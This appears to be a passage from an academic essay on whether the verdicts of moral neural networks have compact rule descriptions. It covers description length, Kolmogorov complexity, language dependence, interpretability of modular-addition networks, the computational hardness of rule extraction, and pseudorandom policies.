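Suppose three networks classify the 1,048,576 cases, and each rule takes 40 bits to write down. About 32 of those bits specify whether each of the 20 features must be present, must be absent or does not matter. The rest encode the verdict and extras such as the m in an m-of-n condition.

**Policy A** is a short code with exceptions. Five rules match 99 percent of the verdicts, and after that the curve stops rising. The rules take 200 bits and the exceptions about 84,700, so the whole description takes about 85,000 bits, or 8 percent of the length of the table. Writing a separate rule for each exception would make the description longer, because each rule would take 40 bits and shorten the list of exceptions by less than 7.

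**Policy B** has a long tail. From four rules upwards, its share of errors is 1/√r, where r is the number of rules.

| Rules | Errors | Bits for rules | Bits for exceptions | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 4,000 | 492,000 | 496,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 40,000 | 212,000 | 252,000 |
| 1,700 | 2.4% | 68,000 | 173,000 | 241,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 400,000 | 85,000 | 485,000 |

The total number of bits is lowest near 1,700 rules. With 100 rules in place, the next rule corrects about 520 cases and saves far more bits than it adds. With 1,700 in place, the next rule corrects between 7 and 8 cases. Each exception removed at that stage saves a little over 5 bits, so the rule saves almost exactly the 40 bits it adds. By 6,500 rules, each new rule corrects only one case, so it is effectively an exception.

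**Policy C** has random verdicts, as if a fair coin had settled every case. Suppose we allow R bits for the rules. There are then about 2<sup>R</sup> possible rule sets, and about 2<sup>N·H(e)</sup> tables lie within an error of e from any one of them. Between them, the rule sets can come this close to most of the 2<sup>N</sup> possible tables only if

R + N·H(e) is at least about N.

For almost every random table, then, saving one bit on exceptions takes at least one more bit of rules. *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* studies this kind of trade-off between the length of an approximation and its share of wrong bits. If we plot the bits for exceptions against the bits for rules, the best possible curve for Policy C is a straight line from 1,048,576 on one axis to 1,048,576 on the other. Every point on the line has the same total, so no description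 is shorter than the table itself.

### A long tail is not the absence of a rule

An investigator might say of both Policy B and Policy C that the list of rules never seems to end. But Policy B has a description less than a quarter as long as its table, while Policy C has none that is noticeably shorter than its table. This difference is decisive because, by the counting argument, most tables have no compact rule set. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the general form of the argument, which is that at most one string in 2<sup>c</sup> has a description more than c bits shorter than itself. Policy B's description is about 800,000 bits shorter than its table, so fewer than one random table in 2<sup>800,000</sup> would do as well. Even if the tail were much slower, with errors falling in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of rules, the total at 1,000 rules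 would be about 750,000 bits, still far shorter than the table.

The total does not show how much of a description is code. Moshe Koppel, whose 1988 definition Semenov and colleagues quote, used the word "sophistication" for the length of the part that describes a string's structure. A random string has high complexity but low sophistication, because it has no structure to describe. The three policies differ in the same way when each has its shortest description:

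| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits for rules | 200 | 68,000 | 0 |
| Bits for exceptions | 84,700 | 173,000 | 1,048,576 |
| Total as a share of the table | 8% | 23% | 100% |

Policy B has by far the largest code of the three. It models a morality with very many rules, each covering a rarer kind of case than the one before. Someone who wants a moral code they can memorise may be just as disappointed by Policy B as by Policy C, but only Policy C fits the claim that there is no rule beyond the list of verdicts.

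The straight line is easy to miss because it is straight only when both axes are in bits. On an ordinary plot of fidelity against rule count, the best possible curve for Policy C starts at 50 percent with no rules and reaches about 54 percent with 100 rules, 61 percent with 1,000, 85 percent with 10,000 and 100 percent with about 26,000. It rises quickly and then more slowly, so it could be mistaken for a long tail. To tell the two apart, an investigator must convert the errors into bits, add the bits for the rules, and check whether the total ever falls well below the length of the table.

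### What a plateau leaves over

A plateau at 99 percent fidelity shows that a short code accounts for most of the verdicts, but it does not show what the other 1 percent are. In Policy A, these 10,486 exceptions could be unrelated quirks, or they could follow a pattern that the search missed or that the rule language cannot express. Finding a sixth rule that correctly handled 5,000 of them would reduce the total from 85,000 bits to about 50,000 and show that the exceptions were partly rule-governed.

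In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, De Rooij and Vitányi drew a curve of this kind for a picture whose structure they knew in advance. They took a 64-by-64 black-and-white image of a cross, inverted 377 of its 4,096 pixels at random, and looked for the best approximation to the noisy image at each compressed size. The errors fell steeply up to about 260 bits and then much more slowly. The approximation at the bend differed from the original cross in only three pixels, so the bend came almost exactly where the structure ended and the noise began. The full noisy image took 3,179 bits, and nearly all the extra bits encoded the inverted pixels.

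A grey-scale picture of a mouse had no such dividing point. More bits kept adding detail, such as eyes and then paws, and only the complete picture captured all the structure. The picture contained hardly any noise, so the slow improvement came from real detail. The tail of a moral network's curve might likewise consist of real distinctions between rare cases, but we could establish that only by examining what the later rules contain.

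### Ranking by rules or by bits

Policies can rank in opposite orders of complexity by rule count and by description length. Suppose Policy A's accuracy had leveled off at only 90 percent with its five rules. Policy B's shortest description would still have 340 times as many rules (1,700), but Policy A's exceptions would take about 492,000 bits, making its description twice as long as Policy B's.

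Fidelity alone is no better as a guide. Policy A with 5 rules and Policy B with 10,000 both reach 99 percent, but Policy B's description is almost six times as long. Policy B's total bits are also nearly equal at 100 and 10,000 rules, although its fidelity rises from 90 to 99 percent. An investigator should report both rule count, which matters to someone who has to learn the rules, and total bits, which bear on how much pattern the verdicts contain.

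### Why real curves are only bounds

Nobody can compute the ideal curve in general. Finding the shortest program that prints a string would require testing every program shorter than the string, but some programs run forever, and *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) explains that no general method can identify all of them. We can run the programs for longer and longer and record the shortest one that has worked so far. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) points out that this estimate reaches the true value after a finite number of steps, but we cannot put a limit on how many. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that the structure function, too, can be approached only from above.

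If we allow only if–then rules about 20 features, there are finitely many rule sets, so the best one is computable in principle. But if each rule takes 40 bits to write down, there are up to 2<sup>200</sup> (about 1.6 × 10<sup>60</sup>) lists of five rules, which is too many to check one by one.

A real curve therefore gives only an upper bound on the shortest description length, just as it gives only a one-sided bound on fidelity. For the noisy cross, De Rooij and Vitányi used an ordinary compression program in place of Kolmogorov complexity, and it needed 2,736 bits for the inverted pixels alone. A plain two-part code could list them in about 1,810. Adding the 260 bits for the cross gives about 2,070 bits, over a thousand fewer than the program needed for the whole noisy image. Their search was also incomplete. Simple step-by-step improvement soon got stuck on poor solutions, and the slower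 method they used instead was still finding small improvements when they stopped it.

Because of this asymmetry, a measured plateau or long tail is firmer evidence than a measured straight line. The five rules of Policy A prove that its verdicts have a description of 85,000 bits, even if a better search might find a shorter one. A straight line shows only that the search found nothing shorter. De Rooij and Vitányi say they would not expect their program to do well on the binary digits of π. A table filled with those digits would probably give a measured line as straight as Policy C's, even though a short program can print every digit.

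Even a perfect search could mislead if it stopped too early. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the ideal curve can take almost any shape that falls at least as fast as the minimum rate. One of their examples follows the line for random strings until the model reaches about 8 percent of the string's length, where the error suddenly drops from one third to one sixth. For a table of our size, the drop would come at about 86,000 bits, or 2,100 rules. An investigator who stopped at 2,000 rules would have seen no difference between the table and coin tosses.

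It is unclear how often such late drops occur outside mathematics. Vereshchagin and Shen discuss the extreme case of strings for which almost nothing short of the complete description helps. Random sampling from a simple source almost never produces such strings, and the two authors consider it a philosophical question whether the real world contains any. *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) argues that it contains none, at least when any program may serve as a model. The paper concludes that two-part codes need a restricted class of models to be useful. For a moral code, the rule language supplies that restriction.

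### Long tail or late plateau?

A slowly rising curve might continue to 100 percent or level off just beyond the last measurement. Suppose an investigator has measured Policy B from 10 to 1,000 rules and finds that an error of 1/√r fits well. This is a power law, a formula in which the error is proportional to a fixed power of r. Now compare it with

error = 0.01 + 1.15 × r<sup>−0.576</sup>,

which levels off with 1 percent of cases unexplained. The two formulas agree almost exactly at 10 and 1,000 rules, and in between they differ by at most about one percentage point. With 1,000 test cases, chance alone could shift a measurement by that much. Yet at 10,000 rules one formula predicts an error of 1 percent and the other 1.6 percent, and the second formula leaves over 10,000 of the 1,048,576 cases without a rule however far the curve extends.

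Rovai (2026), in *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery*, faced a similar choice between formulas when studying programs that accumulate valid equations about arithmetic, logic and lists. Rovai's curves show the number of equations found over time, not fidelity. In all five runs, each 500 rounds long, a formula that levels off fitted the full record better than a power law. But when Rovai fitted both formulas to the first 100 rounds and forecast the other 400, the power law was more accurate in all five. The runs ended with about 900 to 1,200 equations, so they had barely reached the estimated bend in the curve, at about 900 to 1,700.

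Longer records of human work also gave mixed results. Rovai examined the growth of two libraries of computer-checked mathematics. The formula that levels off was about seven times more accurate at forecasting the growth of mathlib, but the power law did better by a factor of 67 for Mathematical Components. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of how the errors of learning programs fall with more data, concludes that where researchers have not run statistical tests or tried rival formulas, a power law is no more than a good candidate.

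Even strong evidence for a power law would not show what causes it. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes three mechanisms that produce power-law curves with indistinguishable shapes. One is a long series of increasingly rare situations, which is how we have pictured Policy B. Another is an average over many processes, each improving at its own steady rate. If a moral network judged cases about promises, theft, medical care and many other topics, each topic might have a short code and a curve that levels off early, yet the average could still look like one long tail. Plotting each topic separately would help distinguish these explanations.

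The total description length is less sensitive to whether the tail levels off. At 1,000 rules, the two formulas for Policy B give nearly the same error and so nearly the same description length, about 252,000 bits. An investigator who cannot tell whether the tail will level off can still conclude that the verdicts are far from random.

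## Could the shape come from the language the rules are written in?

The size of a rule set depends on the language the rules are written in. The three policies in the last section used if–then rules at 40 bits each, and another language would have produced different curves. Changing the language can turn a long tail into an immediate plateau, or give a one-line rule a curve like that of a series of coin tosses.

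### Two short rules that look long

Suppose again that 20 yes-or-no features describe every case. Under a parity policy, an act is wrong when an odd number of the features are yes. Under a majority policy, it is wrong when at least 11 are yes. Each policy takes one sentence to state.

Each policy can also be written as a set of if–then rules. Each rule lists features that must be present or absent, and an act is wrong if any rule applies and "not wrong" otherwise. For parity, every rule must mention all 20 features, because changing any one feature changes the correct verdict. Each rule therefore covers a single case, and the policy needs 524,288 rules. The majority policy needs 167,960 rules, one for each way of choosing 11 features from 20.

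Decision trees do no better. If a path through a tree leaves out even one feature, exactly half the cases at its leaf have an odd number of yeses, so either verdict is right half the time. We can work out the fidelity of the best possible tree at each depth:

| Questions allowed on each path | Maximum number of leaves | Fidelity to parity policy | Fidelity to majority policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 58.8% |
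| 5 | 32 | 50% | 67.1% |
| 9 | 512 | 50% | 73.5% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 50% | 82.9% |
| 19 | 524,288 | 50% | 91.2% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 100% | 100% |

In this language, the majority policy's curve has a long tail. If the tree can use m-of-n questions, as TREPAN's trees do, one question reproduces every verdict and the curve is flat after that. The parity policy looks like Policy C, the coin tosses, because no tree describes it in fewer bits than the table. But an ordered list of 20 m-of-n rules reproduces it exactly. If at least 20 features are present, the act is not wrong; otherwise, if at least 19 are present, it is wrong; and so on down to 1. If the rules can use arithmetic, one line is enough: the act is wrong if the number of yeses leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2.

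Even closely related languages can give different curves. For example, one can divide the 20 features into two groups of ten and write a rule for each of the 512 odd combinations in each group. These 1,024 overlapping rules match the parity policy on 75 percent of cases, failing only when both groups are odd. A decision tree with 1,024 leaves cannot exceed 50.05 percent. But a search that adds one rule at a time would probably miss the overlapping rules, because the first 512 do not improve accuracy.

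The shape also depends on how rule size is measured. On the complexity scale that Odense and d'Avila Garcez use, "at least 11 of 20" gets the maximum score of 1, because its written-out form has 1,847,560 conditions, the most possible for an m-of-n rule with 20 inputs.

These examples also bear on Dancy's holism about reasons, the view that reasons shift with context. The parity policy is as holistic as a policy can be, since adding any feature can make an act wrong or permissible depending on the other 19, yet it has a one-line code. In the majority policy, every feature always counts in the same direction, but the if–then version needs 167,960 rules. A long list of if–then rules is therefore poor evidence of holism.

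### The invariance theorem

A well-known result appears to limit the effect of language. In the 1960s, Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin independently proved the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant c such that

|K<sub>1</sub>(x) − K<sub>2</sub>(x)| < c for every string x,

where K<sub>1</sub>(x) and K<sub>2</sub>(x) are the Kolmogorov complexities of x in the two languages.

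Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) present the short proof as a dialogue with a student in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses Python and LISP as an example. An interpreter written in Python can run LISP programs. Putting this interpreter in front of any LISP program gives a Python program that prints the same string. The shortest Python description of a string x is therefore longer than the shortest LISP description by at most the length of the interpreter, and the same argument works in the other direction. The interpreter's length does not depend on x, so it becomes negligible for long enough strings.

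The theorem applies only when both languages can run any program, and if–then rules cannot. With n features, parity needs 2<sup>n−1</sup> if–then rules, so each extra feature doubles the number of rules, while the arithmetic still takes one line. No constant bounds that difference. A short Python program can apply any list of if–then rules, so a policy with a short list also has a short description in Python, but a policy without a short list may still have a short Python description, as parity does.

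Even between general-purpose languages, the constant may be too large to ignore. In *An Invitation to Algorithmic Information Theory*, Chaitin describes a LISP interpreter that takes 750 lines of Java. At 30 characters a line and 8 bits a character, that is 180,000 bits. Policy A's shortest description was about 156,000 bits shorter than Policy B's, so a 180,000-bit constant could in principle reverse which policy has the shorter description.

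An interpreter written to be short would take far fewer bits. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote Kolmogorov, who expected in 1965 that complexity estimates made in different reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. He concluded that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* was effectively uniquely defined. A few hundred bits would hardly affect the comparison between Policy A and a table of coin tosses. But Policy A's five rules take only 200 bits, so a difference of that size could determine whether a network's code appears to have five rules or fifteen.

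### Predicates made for the purpose

Kolmogorov's estimate applies only to reasonable languages. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s how hard it is to define what makes a language reasonable. He invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, the rest are blue. Goodman also defined "bleen", which reverses the colours. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green".

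The same trick can make any policy look simple. If we define "vetoed" to cover exactly the cases where Policy C's coin came up "wrong", then Policy C has a one-rule code, "if an act is vetoed, it is wrong", and the curve reaches 100 percent at one rule. The definition of "vetoed" now contains the million bits of coin tosses.

*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a programming language built this way, identical to an ordinary one except that one very short program prints a chosen long string. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that such a language exists for any string, and treats the choice of language as a fundamental problem when the strings are short. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, because an interpreter for the language that contains "vetoed" would have to include the table of coin tosses, which would make the theorem's constant about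 as large as the table.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to remove the dependence on language altogether. He reasoned that unnatural computers should be hard for other computers to imitate, so he imagined universal computers imitating one another at random and asked how often each would turn up in the long run. Those frequencies would have given every computer a naturalness score. He proved that no stable set of frequencies exists when all computers are included, and he argued that any other attempt to remove the dependence completely must fail too. Restricting the set to a smaller class of computers can reduce the dependence in some cases.

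### A network that adds with waves

The problem also arises with real networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to do modular addition. It received two numbers from 0 to 112 and had to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually answered almost all the others correctly.

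To a program that builds decision trees, the table of answers looks patternless. A question about the first number alone is useless, since all 113 answers remain equally likely whatever the reply. Suppose a leaf still allows p values of the first number and q values of the second. It covers p × q pairs, but no single answer can be right for more than the smaller of p and q. It follows that a tree with L leaves that asks about one number at a time can have a fidelity of at most

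√(L ÷ 12,769).

With 1,000 leaves, the limit is 28 percent. Reaching 50 percent takes at least 3,193 leaves, reaching 90 percent takes more than 10,300, and an exact copy needs a leaf for every pair. An investigator who saw only this curve might conclude that the network had memorised a table.

Nanda and colleagues examined the weights instead and found a short trigonometric procedure. The network represents each number as a position on a circle, using the sine and cosine of an angle. For a number a and a frequency k, the angle is wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network then combines the two inputs using identities such as

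cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

Finally, it scores each possible answer c by a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over five frequencies w, and chooses the answer with the highest score. For the correct answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. For every other answer the cosines are smaller.

Two checks support this description. A sum of these cosines accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network perform much worse, while removing everything except the five made it perform better.

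Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the network's middle layer does its part of the calculation. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained it for a variant of the network in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. Each neuron in that variant in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle, and these areas add up to approximately the area under a curve. Yip and colleagues judge an explanation by how much computation it takes to check the layer's behaviour, so a list of the layer's outputs for every input does not count as an explanation.

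In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks. Earlier work had divided such networks into "clocks", which add angles as Nanda and colleagues described, and "pizzas", which average two positions on the circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the two kinds were nearly identical and that the clock mechanism does not arise naturally in practice. Neurons in the first layer respond to the sum of a wave in one input number and a wave in the other.

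Networks also use more frequencies than the arithmetic requires. With exact calculation and the modulus of 113 used here, one frequency would be enough, but the best wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) show in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. In the simpler networks studied by He, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, each neuron follows one frequency and gives a noisy signal, and the noise cancels when many neurons' signals are combined. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained on its own need not settle on one frequency.

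The revised accounts still describe the trained networks in terms of waves, and in that language the addition table has a very short description.

### The wrong kind of wave

Using waves is not always enough, because there are different kinds. In *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), Nguyen trained the same type of transformer to multiply numbers from 1 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Earlier researchers had looked for waves in networks trained on multiplication, taking the numbers in their usual order. The networks seemed to use every frequency, with no small set standing out.

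Nguyen put the numbers in a different order. Each number from 1 to 112 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 113. If we label each number by its exponent, multiplication becomes addition, because multiplying two powers of 3 means adding their exponents. For example, 9 is 3<sup>2</sup> and 27 is 3<sup>3</sup>, so their product is 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, which leaves a remainder of 17.

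| Measured on the same trained weights | Usual order | Order by exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the waves (0 = evenly spread, 1 = fully concentrated) | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Frequencies that stand out | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons that follow a single frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The network was the same in both columns. It looked complex because of the order in which the earlier researchers had listed the numbers. But Nguyen knew what the network was computing, and could use the mathematics of multiplication to decide which order to try. Nobody has a comparable theory of moral judgement for choosing the right terms to describe a moral network.

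### Restrictions that make a curve informative

Finding rules that match a network means little if investigators may choose any language for them after studying it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this for a popular test of whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Researchers look for a translation between the network's internal activity and the algorithm's steps, then alter the activity and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, language models whose weights were still random matched an algorithm perfectly. The test is informative only if researchers limit the permitted translations beforehand.

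Investigators can take the same precaution with rule languages by choosing one beforehand. By the counting argument, a short description in that language is very unlikely to be a coincidence. They can also list 1,000 languages in advance and try them all. This makes a lucky success at most 1,000 times more likely, and stating which language worked adds only about 10 bits to the description.

Investigators can also allow new predicates but charge for them. The total description length then becomes

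bits for definitions + bits for rules + bits for exceptions.

Defining "vetoed" takes about 1,048,576 bits, so the one-rule code for Policy C saves nothing. Nguyen's reordering would easily save more bits than it takes to specify. An arbitrary order for 112 numbers takes about 606 bits, and this order takes even fewer because "powers of 3" generates it, while the full multiplication table would take about 85,000. A definition also needs to be stated only once, however many rules use it, so a predicate that appears in hundreds of rules can have a long definition and still shorten the total description.

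The definitions must be written in some starting language, so the problem Müller could not eliminate returns in a milder form. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing a way of encoding things, and suggests that arguing that an encoding is natural is easier than arguing that a machine is. In our example, investigators would have to defend the 20 features and the ways of combining them, and they could redraw the curve with a few alternatives to see whether its shape stayed the same.

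For moral judgements, the hardest choice is the vocabulary. A language that includes "cruel" and "unfair" might yield a short code, but calling an act cruel is already close to calling it wrong, so the definition of "cruel" could contain much of the judgement the code was supposed to explain. The code's length should therefore include a definition of "cruel" in non-moral terms, even if the only adequate definition is a long list of cruel acts. A vocabulary with too few terms causes the opposite mistake, as with the false plateau in data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare.

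## When extraction fails, how strong is the evidence that no compact rule exists?

When an investigator fails to find a compact rule in a network, the network may not contain one, or the search may have missed it. How strongly the failure counts against a compact rule depends on how often that kind of search finds one when it exists.

### Putting a number on an empty search

A failed extraction is strong evidence against a compact rule only if the method usually finds such rules when they exist. Suppose an investigator initially gives a network a 50 percent chance of following a compact rule, as if it were drawn at random from 100 networks that follow one and 100 that do not. A method that recovers 90 percent of compact rules fails on 10 networks in the first group and all 100 in the second. Only 10 of those 110 failures come from networks with a compact rule, so a failure lowers the chance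 that this network has one from 50 percent to 9 percent. A method that recovers only 30 percent fails on 70 networks in the first group, so 70 of its 170 failures come from networks with a compact rule, and the chance falls only to 41 percent.

The calculation is an application of Bayes' theorem, which here takes the form

odds after failure = odds before failure × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − f),

where s is the share of compact rules that the method recovers, and f is the share of networks without a compact rule for which it reports one anyway. The examples assume that f is 0.

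People with different views of morality will start with different odds. A particularist might give a compact rule a chance of 20 percent and a generalist 80 percent:

| Chance of a compact rule before the search | After failure by a method that recovers 30% | After failure by a method that recovers 60% | After failure by a method that recovers 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 9% |
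| 80% | 74% | 62% | 29% |

The counting argument does not settle the starting odds, because a network trained on human judgements is not a table picked at random.

The recovery rate is easier to estimate, because an investigator can measure it with a planted-rule test, which runs the method on networks that follow a known rule and counts how often it recovers the rule. Small tests give only rough estimates. If a method recovers nine planted rules out of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate runs from 56 percent to almost 100 percent. At 56 percent, a failure would lower a 50 percent probability that a compact rule exists only to 31 percent. The planted rules must also be of the kinds that the network might follow. Suppose a method recovers 90 percent of if–then rules but none of the wave-based procedures that networks use for modular addition. If half of all compact rules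 are wave-based, the method's overall recovery rate is 45 percent, and its failure lowers the same 50 percent probability only to 35 percent.

Trying several methods helps if they miss different rules. If a compact rule is as likely as not to exist, and each of five methods would recover 30 percent of such rules, then failure by all five lowers the chance that one exists from 50 to 14 percent, provided their failures are independent. If all five miss the same rules, the chance falls only to 41 percent, the same as after one failure.

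If any program counts as a rule, more searching cannot turn this evidence into proof. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* describes Gregory Chaitin's theorem that every formal system of mathematics has a limit L. The system cannot prove that any particular string's Kolmogorov complexity exceeds L, although nearly all long strings are far more complex than that. L is often no more than a few thousand bits. Policy C's table of coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, but nobody could prove that it exceeds a few thousand. Proof is possible in a narrower rule language. For example, the parity policy provably needs 524,288 if–then rules.

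### How a search misses a short rule

Most tree-building programs are greedy, meaning they add whichever question helps most at each step. Suppose two of our 20 features are "the first child gets a present" and "the second child gets a present", and an act is wrong when exactly one of the children gets one. A tree with four leaves reproduces this policy. But neither question helps on its own, since half of all acts are wrong whether or not the first child gets a present, and the same is true for the second. All 20 questions look equally useless, so the program either stops with a fidelity of 50 percent or picks a question at random.

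If the search picks at random, it has a one in ten chance of starting with one of the children, and it then finds the other immediately. Otherwise it splits the cases by an irrelevant feature and faces the same problem on both branches. Averaged over many runs, fidelity is 55 percent with two questions on each path, 68 percent with five, 86 percent with ten and 96 percent with fifteen. An investigator would see a curve with a long tail, and the exact tree would have about 22,000 leaves on average. Because this search recovers the four-leaf tree in only one run out of ten, its failure would lower the probability that a compact rule exists only from 50 to 47 percent.

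A program that considered features in pairs would find this rule easily, since 20 features form only 190 pairs. But with 1,000 features, there are about 500,000 pairs, 166 million groups of three and 41 billion groups of four.

Searches also miss rules that apply to few cases. A rule that requires 12 particular features to be present covers 256 of the 1,048,576 cases, so a random sample of 10,000 will include two or three of them. Any two of those cases will also agree by chance on about four of the other eight features, so the sample gives little indication of which features matter. The search may then treat the cases as unrelated exceptions. TREPAN generates extra cases for branches of its tree that have too few, but this helps with a rare rule only after the tree has reached the right branch. Sampling is harder still for networks that take text as input, because random strings of words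 do not describe moral cases.

### The hardness of finding a smallest rule set

A better program could avoid these mistakes, but some limits probably apply to every efficient program. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) introduces these limits with the example of a salad bar. A diner who wants the best possible salad has to consider whole salads, because two delicious ingredients may taste terrible together. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and imagining one each second would take 34 years. Each additional ingredient doubles the number.

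Choosing the best salad is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" here means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem quickly, but nobody has proved it.

Zhou reports a 1996 result by Golea that extracting rules from trained networks is NP-hard in many cases, and that extracting them directly from data is too. An investigator who ignores the network and works from the data may therefore face the same difficulty.

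*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies simpler questions about single verdicts. It compares neural networks with perceptrons (networks without hidden layers) and with decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
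| Can changing at most k features reverse this verdict? | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Do these features guarantee the verdict? | Easy | Easy | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| Do any k features of this case guarantee its verdict? | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy | Harder (Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete) |
| How many cases with these features get the verdict "wrong"? | Easy | Hardest (#P-complete) | Hardest (#P-complete) |

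The second question is whether a single if–then rule holds without exception. For a neural network, even checking a proposed rule is hard in general, and finding the shortest rule that covers a given case is probably harder. The last question is what a rule's exact fidelity is on the cases it covers. Estimating fidelity is much easier, because 10,000 random cases are enough to measure it to within about one percentage point. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that in practice people can often evaluate a network only one input at a time.

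These results concern the worst case. If the usual assumptions are true, every efficient method fails on some networks, but moral networks may not be among them. The results also describe how difficulty grows with size, so they don't prevent extraction in a small domain. With 20 features, there are about 3.5 billion possible conditions for an if–then rule, and a computer can check them all. With 100 features, there are more than 10<sup>30</sup> cases, which is too many to check.

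The investigator also doesn't need the smallest rule set, because a good approximation would be enough to establish that a compact rule exists. If a search found 50 rules equivalent to Policy A's five, they would take 2,000 bits instead of 200, which is a small difference beside the 84,700 bits for exceptions. But even a good approximation can be hard to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the search for circuits, small groups of units that reproduce some of a network's behaviour without the rest. Finding a circuit below a given size is NP-hard even when it has to reproduce the output for only one input, and many such problems stay hard when an approximate answer will do. Barceló and colleagues had proved that some questions are easier for networks with few layers, but Adolfi and colleagues found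 that limiting the number of layers does not remove the difficulty for circuits. They found efficient methods for less ambitious goals, such as finding a circuit that may include superfluous units but has at least one unit it cannot work without.

A principle can also be short but take a lot of computation to apply. "Choose the act with the best consequences" is an example, and Stenseke finds that most problems posed by the major moral theories are intractable if the answer has to be ideal. A network performs a limited number of steps on each case, so it has to use shortcuts, such as scoring each consequence separately. If someone labelled the training cases by an intractable principle, the rules extracted from the network would describe its shortcuts, and might form a long list even though the principle fits in one sentence.

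### Short programs that look like chance

Some short programs are designed so that no efficient search can find them. A pseudorandom function, for example, has a short program and a secret key. Without the key, no efficient observer can tell its outputs from coin tosses, even if they choose the inputs.

Ordinary software uses functions of this kind. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* describes how JAX, a programming library for machine learning, produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with a cipher. Policy D is a moral policy made in the same way. It numbers the 1,048,576 cases, encrypts each number with a 128-bit key, and labels the act wrong if the first bit of the result is 1. The cipher and the key might take 10,000 bits to describe, about 1 percent of the length of the table. But even an investigator who had the whole table and knew the cipher would have no known practical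 way to recover the key. Trying all 2<sup>128</sup> keys at a billion billion per second would take about 11 trillion years.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* measures how much structure an observer with limited computing time can find. It uses the two-part code but allows only programs that run within a time limit. The paper calls the length of the best such program the data's epiplexity, and the number of bits needed for what that program leaves unexplained the data's time-bounded entropy. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string. The paper proves that, for an observer who has only polynomial time and does not know the seed, this string has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Policy D's verdicts, written out in order, are a string of this kind with the key as the seed. The observer's best description of them therefore has almost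 no rules and about a million bits of exceptions, like the best description of Policy C.

For any particular key, a short, fast program still prints the whole table. Policy D therefore has a compact rule that is easy to run but practically impossible to find from its verdicts. Whether such functions exist depends on the unproved assumption that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

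An investigator could also use epiplexity to check for structure without writing rules. They would train a second network to predict the first one's verdicts and record how many bits it needs to encode each new verdict as it learns. Suppose it needs an average of 0.35 bits per verdict over 100,000 verdicts and 0.2 by the end. The area between the learning curve and its final level is then (0.35 − 0.2) × 100,000, or 15,000 bits, which roughly estimates the structure the second network has absorbed. If rule extraction failed on the same verdicts, this result would suggest that the extraction method was weak or the rule language unsuitable. The check cannot distinguish Policy C from Policy D, because for both the second network would still need about one bit per new verdict at the end.

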